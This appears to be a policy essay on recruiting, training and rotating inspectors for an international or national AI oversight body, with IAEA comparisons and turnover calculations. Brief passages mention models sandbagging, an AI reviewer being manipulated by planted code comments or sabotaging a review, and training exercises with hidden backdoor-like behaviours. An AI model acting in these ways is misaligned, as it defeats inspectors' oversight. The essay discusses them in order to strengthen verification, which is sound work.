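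Inspectors' independence is harder to protect when an industry has few employers. A nuclear engineer from one national laboratory can inspect plants in a hundred countries that have no connection with it. Almost every AI inspector with recent frontier experience would have worked for one of the companies under inspection, and might still own shares in it and know staff at its rivals. The oversight body could require inspectors to sell their shares and bar them from inspecting their former employer for a few years. If these former employees came equally from six main developers, five sixths of them could still inspect any one company. But if half came from the same company, only half could inspect it, and it would probably be among the most important to inspect.

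A strict geographical quota for every post would make it even harder to find people who can test models. Counting inspectors by nationality rather than by where they have worked would help somewhat, because AI companies employ many foreigners. An Indian researcher from a Californian company would count towards India's share. But a team of such researchers could have ten nationalities and still share the habits of thought they learned at one company. An AI agency should therefore publish its inspectors' previous employers as well as their nationalities, which the IAEA doesn't do.

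The other three tasks offer a better way to widen the membership, because far more countries have auditors, investigators, data-centre technicians and cybersecurity specialists than have frontier AI companies. This matters for the treaty's legitimacy as well as for staffing. *Who watches the watchers* analysed 128 historical arms control agreements and found that countries' monitoring powers and compliance burdens have tended to rise together, while their power to contest findings has lagged behind. Its author fears that poorer countries would carry the burden of AI verification without the authority. Jobs in the inspectorate wouldn't give those countries a vote, but would give them people who understand how it reaches its conclusions.

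Borrowing experts looks more attractive for AI than for nuclear work, because a company could lend an engineer who knows the latest methods and the agency wouldn't have to match the salary. But the engineer would have to inspect either the employer who still pays them or its competitors, who could reasonably refuse to admit someone who would see their secrets. Governments that own or promote an AI industry have a similar conflict, and governments currently have few frontier specialists to lend.

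Experts on loan can still build testing tools, teach courses and explain new techniques, which is roughly how the IAEA uses many of its cost-free experts. They shouldn't enter a developer's premises or help decide what the agency concludes about it. National bodies such as AISI could eventually become what government laboratories are for the IAEA, places where people learn to examine the technology without working for its makers. They would have to grow first, because hiring 50 testers away from an institute with little more than 100 technical staff would wreck it.

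### What a common course could teach

Like the IAEA's recruits, most AI researchers would arrive not knowing how to inspect. Most have never had to establish a fact that someone wanted to hide from them. A common course would also help former auditors and former machine-learning engineers work in the same team. The objection to such a course is that AI changes too fast. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 protocols for chemical weapons inspection still largely work, but that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. At the fastest rate, they could change more than twice in the 16 months the IAEA takes to get from advertising a job to finishing the recruit's training.

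How serious this is depends on the subject. The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Subject | What inspectors would practise | How long it should stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Law and access | Which rooms, files and people the agreement lets them see | Until the agreement changes |
| Evidence | Recording who found what, and preserving logs without altering them | Many years |
| Interviewing | Asking engineers open questions and comparing their accounts | Many years |
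| Chip accounting | Checking inventories, serial numbers, transfers and destruction records | Several years, with updates for new hardware |
| Data-centre security | Testing access controls and looking for ways to copy weights | One to three years |
| Model testing | Measuring dangerous capabilities and detecting sandbagging | Months |
| Model internals | Interpreting what happens inside a model | Months |

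AISI's work shows how quickly the lower rows can change. Beaumont reports that in 2025 it built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, experimented with ways to detect sandbagging and introduced new statistical methods for judging its evaluations. A course written in January 2025 would have been missing all three by December. The IAEA's AI workshop that January concluded that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data". Inspectors taught this would be poorly prepared to inspect the systems of late 2026.

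A shorter common course, perhaps of two or three months, could cover the subjects that change slowly. Recruits would then specialise, and the testers would learn from people who are currently testing models. Everyone would need regular updates. One week of training every three months would take up about 9 per cent of an inspector's working days, slightly more than the share of a seven-year IAEA career spent on the introductory course. That seems manageable, but managers would have to keep the updates going even when inspections fall behind.

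Unlike the IAEA, an AI agency could own much of its practice material. At 2025 prices, a cluster of 64 H100s would cost about $2 million. Instructors could run permitted jobs on it, hide a forbidden training run among them, falsify part of the log and ask trainees to work out what happened. They could also plant a hidden behaviour in a small model and see which trainees find it. AISI already gives away testing software the agency could use, including a general tool called Inspect and one for practising control of AI systems.

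Because such exercises are easy to copy, every trainee could get the same one, and instructors could compare the scores with those of earlier classes. They could also repeat the exercise with experienced inspectors to see whose knowledge is out of date.

But trainees can't learn what 100,000 chips look like from a cluster of 64, and invented records are tidier than those of a company whose staff change plans every day. They would still need time in real data centres and at developers, so the agency would depend on hosts, as the IAEA does. Because there are so few frontier developers, the law or treaty should guarantee training access so that the agency doesn't have to rely on invitations. Otherwise the companies it inspects most would also decide what its recruits see.

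### How much could AI agents inspect?

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do much of the inspectors' reading. Suppose a large developer makes a million changes to its code each month. If a person needed five minutes to check each change, checking them all would take about 570 full-time inspectors. If an AI tool checked them instead and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, three or four inspectors could review those flags, spending half an hour on each.

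The IAEA already handles public information in a somewhat similar way. Krawec describes a system that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, labels them by country and predicts how relevant they are. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries, each spending between five minutes and an hour a day on the task.

Automated review could also protect trade secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI could screen a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell human inspectors only about possible violations. According to the paper, inspectors would have to be sure that the right review takes place every time, and that the AI is competent, resists manipulation and isn't sabotaging the review.

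The second difficulty, which has no equivalent in nuclear safeguards, is that the company being inspected could mislead the AI that inspectors use to review its code. A gamma-ray detector can be faulty, but nothing a plant operator writes can change its reading. A developer, or one of its AI agents, might write code comments that steer the reviewing AI towards a harmless explanation. The AI Frontiers commentary would let inspectors search a company's records with the company's own agents or with outside ones they trust. The company's agents would know its systems best, but relying on them alone would mean trusting the company to report on itself.

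The most capable models come from the companies under inspection, so an agency that uses outside agents has to consider who made them. The agency could run several developers' models on its own computers and compare their results. It could also insert known violations into test copies of the records and count how many each model finds. If 20 of the million code changes broke the rules and the tool caught 90 per cent of them, it would miss two, so inspectors would have to read some unflagged changes too.

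Brundage hopes that more capable AI will provide credible "AI auditors" for the details that are hardest to check, but says nobody knows how far this will work. Even if AI agents became better than staff at finding violations, an AI oversight body would have good reason to let people draw its conclusions, as the IAEA does, because governments will want a person to answer for an accusation. The number of inspectors it would still need is less certain. Agents could reduce the number of people who read logs, and the agency would then need a larger share of staff who can test the agents, question engineers and explain a finding to a hostile government.

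### Who may refuse an inspector?

The IAEA lets a state reject any inspector without giving a reason. A developer with the same right could block nearly everyone qualified, leaving only people with no frontier experience. It could object to its own former employees because of a conflict of interest or a grudge, and to everyone else from the industry because they had worked for a competitor.

Developers can have legitimate reasons to object to an inspector, who might pass a training technique to a rival, even unintentionally, or be in a legal dispute with the company. National law could allow objections on a short list of such grounds, if the developer provides evidence and objects within a few days. The oversight body or a court would decide, and a substitute would carry out the inspection in the meantime. Otherwise a developer could object just to gain time, and with AI a few days may be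 all a violator needs.

States have a stronger claim to a veto over inspectors, because they can refuse to join. Frontier AI is militarily valuable, and a foreign inspector who understands it well enough to detect a violation would also know what is worth stealing. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that inspections would change little because companies already leak so much. That argument is unlikely to reassure governments that are trying to stop the leaks.

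In MIRI's draft, the inspected country and the country that requested a challenge inspection must both approve the team. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which makes sense because inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours, too little time to negotiate names. But the draft has no rule for what happens if a country approves too few people, or none who understand the technology at issue. The Executive Council must also agree to each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger some inspections automatically. The Council couldn't block those, but the inspected country could still refuse to approve the inspectors.

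The Additional Protocol's default, under which each inspector is accepted unless the state objects by a deadline, would be a better starting point. A treaty could then limit the number of refusals, but a simple percentage wouldn't be enough. In 2023 Iran removed only a few inspectors, but it chose those who knew most about enrichment. In a corps of 275, a state that could refuse 10 per cent could reject 27 people, perhaps including every specialist in model testing. The limit would have to apply separately to each speciality, and the agency would need several inspectors in each whom the state had already accepted.

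## How long AI inspectors should serve

Limits on service are meant to bring in fresh knowledge, return trained people to their home countries, reduce the number of weak performers, and keep inspectors from getting too close to those they inspect. An AI oversight body would want all of these results, but a limit may not be the best way to get them.

### Keeping up with the technology

An AI inspector whose seven-year tour ended this month would have started in December 2019, five months before OpenAI published GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model before it. ChatGPT came out almost three years into the tour. Little of what the inspector first learned about testing models would be useful today.

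Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, called 12 months "an eternity in AI", equivalent to three generations of frontier models. At that rate, a seven-year tour would span 21 generations.

New recruits know methods that developers haven't published, which is a strong argument for hiring some every year. But dismissing an experienced inspector only frees a post and a salary, and a growing agency can create those without dismissing anyone.

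Turnover alone couldn't keep an inspectorate up to date. Suppose inspectors stopped learning about frontier AI on the day they left industry. Under a strict seven-year limit, the average inspector would be three and a half years out of date. To reduce that to one year, the agency would need a two-year limit, and a corps of 275 would have to replace about 138 people a year. Inspectors therefore have to keep learning on the job, and if they can do that in their fifth year, they can do it in their ninth. AI developers face the same pace of change, and they seem to keep researchers who started before GPT-3.

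Interviewing skill and knowledge of the law stay useful much longer than knowledge of any model, and knowledge of a developer's history may be the hardest to replace. Suppose a company tells inspectors in 2028 that it has switched off a monitoring system for two weeks of repairs, and the system stays off for four months. If the company gives the same explanation in 2034, an inspector who remembers the first case will ask for the repair records at once. A newcomer may find only a note in the file that the matter was closed. The company's engineers may have changed several times by then, so the experienced inspector could be the only person present who was involved in 2028.

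### Returning nationals and weak performers

An international body would have good reason to want its inspectors to return to their home countries, because most countries have few people who understand frontier AI. This hardly matters for a national body. But an inspector from Chile or Kenya doesn't have to go home when a contract ends. Much of the work that suits former nuclear inspectors is in state laboratories and regulators, whereas the best-paid work for a former AI inspector is at a private company, most likely in the United States. A limit on service could therefore move trained people from the international agency to those companies.

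Home governments could prevent some of this by keeping a job open for each of their nationals at the agency. The agency could also lend an inspector to the home country's AI institute for a year, so that the country benefits from the inspector's training without the agency losing the inspector permanently.

The limit is easier to justify as a way to remove weak inspectors, because AI companies will hire away the good ones. Suppose a tenth of recruits are weak, and that 15 per cent of good inspectors resign each year but only 5 per cent of weak ones. If managers never dismiss anybody, weak inspectors will make up about 14 per cent of the corps under a seven-year limit and 19 per cent with careers of up to 20 years. If everyone is equally likely to resign, as in the simplest model of the IAEA, the limit does not change that share.

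The remedy is still slow, because a weak inspector can stay for seven years. Regularly testing inspectors on the recruits' practice exercises would give managers evidence for retraining, moving or dismissing someone sooner. The tests would be less useful for judging whether someone writes clear reports or stands up to a company's lawyers.

### Closeness to developers and the next job

Limiting how long inspectors serve stops them from growing too close to a company's engineers, but so does transferring them to another company, as the NRC does at American reactors. A limit also makes every inspector look for another job, and in AI the most likely next employer is one of the companies under inspection.

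Higher pay can make such a move attractive to staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the senior researchers it hired from developers could presumably go back. Most offers for the job advertised in its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which has a July 2026 deadline, are between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension. The top of that range is less than half of the $500,000 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give as the lower end of a senior frontier engineer's pay.

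Not everyone who leaves the institute goes to a developer. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser there, now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit focused on AI safety, according to his interview in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Others may go to auditing firms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

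If a corps of 275 inspectors lost 39 people a year to a seven-year limit and half of them joined one of six large developers, each company would gain about three former inspectors a year, or about 16 over five years. They could help the company understand and follow the rules, but they would also know how rivals train their models, where rivals' security is weak, and how inspectors decide what to check. Secrets about another country's centrifuges are much less useful to a former nuclear inspector who joins a power company.

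The hope of a private job can also affect inspectors' decisions before they leave, though the evidence from other regulators is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined lawyers at the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. On the whole, its results suggest that the prospect of a private job led the lawyers to enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill.

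An AI inspector's position has something in common with both. Finding a well-hidden violation would impress any employer, but nobody outside the inspectorate would notice if the inspector let a doubtful test result pass. The patent study is probably the better guide for small, frequent judgements like whether to accept a test result.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period stops people from taking certain jobs for some time after they leave a post. In the United States, a 2004 law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking pay from that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Congress passed it after the official in charge of examining Riggs Bank went to work there.

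AI bodies mostly rely on general rules about the jobs public servants can take after they leave. EU staff must tell their institution about any job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years' work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can require civil servants to get approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. Neither the EU AI Office nor the British institute appears to publish a stricter rule for people who test frontier models.

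Applied to AI, the American banking rule would make inspectors less likely to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, because it would bar them from working for a company they had inspected. But it wouldn't stop them from taking the company's secrets to its competitors, where those secrets are most valuable. Preventing that would mean barring inspectors from the competitors as well. Because there are so few frontier developers, the two bans together would exclude a specialist from nearly the whole industry.

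That could make recruitment very difficult unless the agency pays people while they wait. A specialist who could earn $500,000 at a developer but receives the IAEA's starting pay of about $107,000 during a one-year wait would lose about $393,000. That loss is equivalent to a pay cut of $56,000 a year over a seven-year tour, but nearly $200,000 a year over a two-year contract. A long waiting period therefore doesn't fit well with short contracts, although people on short contracts are the most likely to return to industry.

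The agency's own cost would be modest. If 20 people a year left to work for developers and each received a year's pay, the agency would spend about $2.1 million a year, or 7 per cent of what 275 inspectors would earn at the starting rate.

A one-year wait may be long enough for some secrets to go out of date. By Tarassenko's count, the industry would have moved on three generations by then, so a training method the inspector saw would have lost much of its value. Knowledge of a company's security layout or of how inspectors choose their checks could stay useful for longer. The specialist's skills would also become dated, so the agency should allow research at a university or another public body during the wait.

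### Contracts at existing AI bodies

The EU AI Office already has limits on how long staff can serve, much like the IAEA's. In 2024 it advertised for technology specialists as contract staff, who can normally work for the European Commission for at most six years. Temporary staff in permanent posts can have a contract of up to four years, extended once by up to two. Permanent officials have no such limit, but they normally have to pass an open competition first. The first specialists from the 2024 recruitment would reach the six-year limit in 2030.

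Britain's institute began with much shorter terms. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised an engineering post for 12 to 24 months, open to fixed-term staff and to people on loan from other employers. A more senior post had the same length. The institute was willing to explore secondments from current employers for applicants who didn't meet the civil service's nationality rules.

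In its 2026 advertisement for a security engineer, the institute gives no end date and seeks someone who wants to specialise "over the coming years". This suggests that it now expects some people to stay longer, though it still takes others on secondment.

The table shows how many recruits each limit would require per 100 posts if everyone stayed exactly until the limit.

| Contract | Normal maximum | Recruits per year |
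|---|---|---|
| IAEA fixed-term staff | 7 years | 14 |
| EU contract staff, and temporary staff in permanent posts | 6 years | 17 |
| British institute, posts advertised in 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 50 to 100 |

Actual turnover depends on extensions and resignations, and none of these AI bodies appears to publish a turnover rate. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page quotes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, so both have left those posts since the institute opened in 2023. Two departures are too few to show how long the rest of its more than 100 technical staff tend to stay.

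More staff may leave because the British government is disbanding the institute's parent department and moving its work to a new one. Tarassenko asked for assurances that the institute could keep up its momentum during the change. A specialist who has a good outside offer and is unsure whom they will report to has an obvious reason to leave, even if their contract would let them stay.

### Evaluators inside companies

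Whether to keep postings short becomes a more practical question if inspectors work inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Its sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

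Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call this "a very, very long wait", but it leaves little time to hire and train evaluators. At the IAEA's pace of about 16 months from advertisement to the end of training, recruiters would have to publish the first vacancies within two months of the Act becoming law.

Celeste Maloy, one of the bill's sponsors, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An evaluator who has spent ten years around the same researchers may no longer offer an outside view, but one who has just arrived doesn't know which engineer to ask. Brundage warns that some specific but important changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, which would leave no time to study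 the company after something has gone wrong.

Suppose an evaluator needs six months to learn how a company works, and each company has a team of 12.

| Time at one company | Share of the posting spent learning | Newcomers per year in the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 12 |
| 2 years | 25% | 6 |
| 3 years | 17% | 4 |
| 5 years | 10% | 2 or 3 |
| 10 years | 5% | 1 |

Postings longer than three years save little additional learning time, while the risk of excessive trust presumably keeps growing. About three years therefore seems a reasonable starting point, with one evaluator in the team replaced every three months so that experienced colleagues can introduce each newcomer. The NRC's ten-year limit is a poor guide because reactors change much more slowly than AI systems.

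Rotating evaluators between AI developers carries a risk that rotating inspectors between power plants doesn't. An evaluator who moves straight from one developer to its closest rival brings recent knowledge of the first developer's unreleased models. Even an honest person might give something away by asking an unusually well-informed question. Six months at headquarters between postings would reduce the risk and give evaluators time to write up what they had learned and study new test methods. Six teams of 12 would then need 84 evaluators instead of 72, because a seventh of them would be at headquarters at any time.

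Companies would probably still object, especially if an evaluator had seen a training method that gave one company its lead. The agency could keep that evaluator at headquarters for longer, or send them to a company that already uses the method. Keeping each evaluator at one company permanently would protect secrets better, but it would give up the outside view that is the point of having government evaluators.

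### Three designs compared

An inspectorate can combine these rules in many ways. Three simple designs, each with 275 inspectors, show the main choices:

- **Strict limit.** Everybody leaves after seven years.
- **Career service.** Inspectors can stay for up to 20 years, and move between companies.
- **Core and specialists.** A core of 165 investigators, auditors and security experts can stay for up to 20 years. Another 110 specialists in model testing serve for up to four.

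The calculation assumes that the agency hires at an even rate and that 10 per cent of inspectors resign each year. That is twice the rate in the earlier IAEA example, because AI companies pay so well. If a share s of inspectors stays from one year to the next and nobody serves longer than T years, a group of N needs N × (−ln s) / (1 − s^T) recruits a year. The last column repeats the calculation with 25 per cent resigning.

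| Design | Recruits per year | Average service so far | Inspectors with less than two years' service | Inspectors with more than five years' service | Recruits per year if 25% resign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 56 | 3.1 years | 100 | 59 | 91 |
| Career service | 33 | 6.7 years | 59 | 147 | 79 |
| Core and specialists | 53 | 4.8 years | 96 | 88 | 94 |

If a quarter of the inspectors resign every year, an agency needs only 12 more recruits under the strict limit than under the career service, because few inspectors stay seven years under either. An agency that pays too little to keep its staff would gain little by abolishing the limit until it raised pay or improved the work.

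The strict limit is easy to explain and treats everyone alike. It also opens posts to more countries, which would matter in an international agency. The best objection is that it makes good inspectors seek jobs at the companies they inspect, by a date known in advance. Longer waiting periods can reduce that danger, but they would apply to many leavers and put off some of the recruits needed to replace them.

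A career service keeps the most experience and loses the fewest people to developers. But if companies hire away the best testers, the agency may be left with people nobody else wants, whose knowledge of frontier models may date from the year they joined. Regular tests and retraining would help only if managers acted on poor results. The IAEA and the UN have both had difficulty dealing with underperformance, which is a reason to doubt that managers would.

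With a core and specialists, the agency would hire nearly as many new people as under the strict limit, but would have 50% more staff with over five years' service. Half of the specialists would have joined within the last two years, while the core staff would remember each developer's history. This suits the different rates at which their knowledge goes out of date, and on these assumptions it looks like the best of the three options.

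The specialists who leave most often would also know the most about unreleased models and have the best chance of a job with the companies that make them. A specialist in the last year of a contract therefore shouldn't be able to clear a model alone. A core inspector who expects to stay could share responsibility for each finding, but only if they understand the test well enough to disagree. So the agency would need some model testers among its core inspectors, and would have to pay them enough to stay.

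It would also need a fair way for specialists to compete for those permanent posts. A fixed limit on these posts could force the agency to choose between equally good people, as happened at the IAEA.
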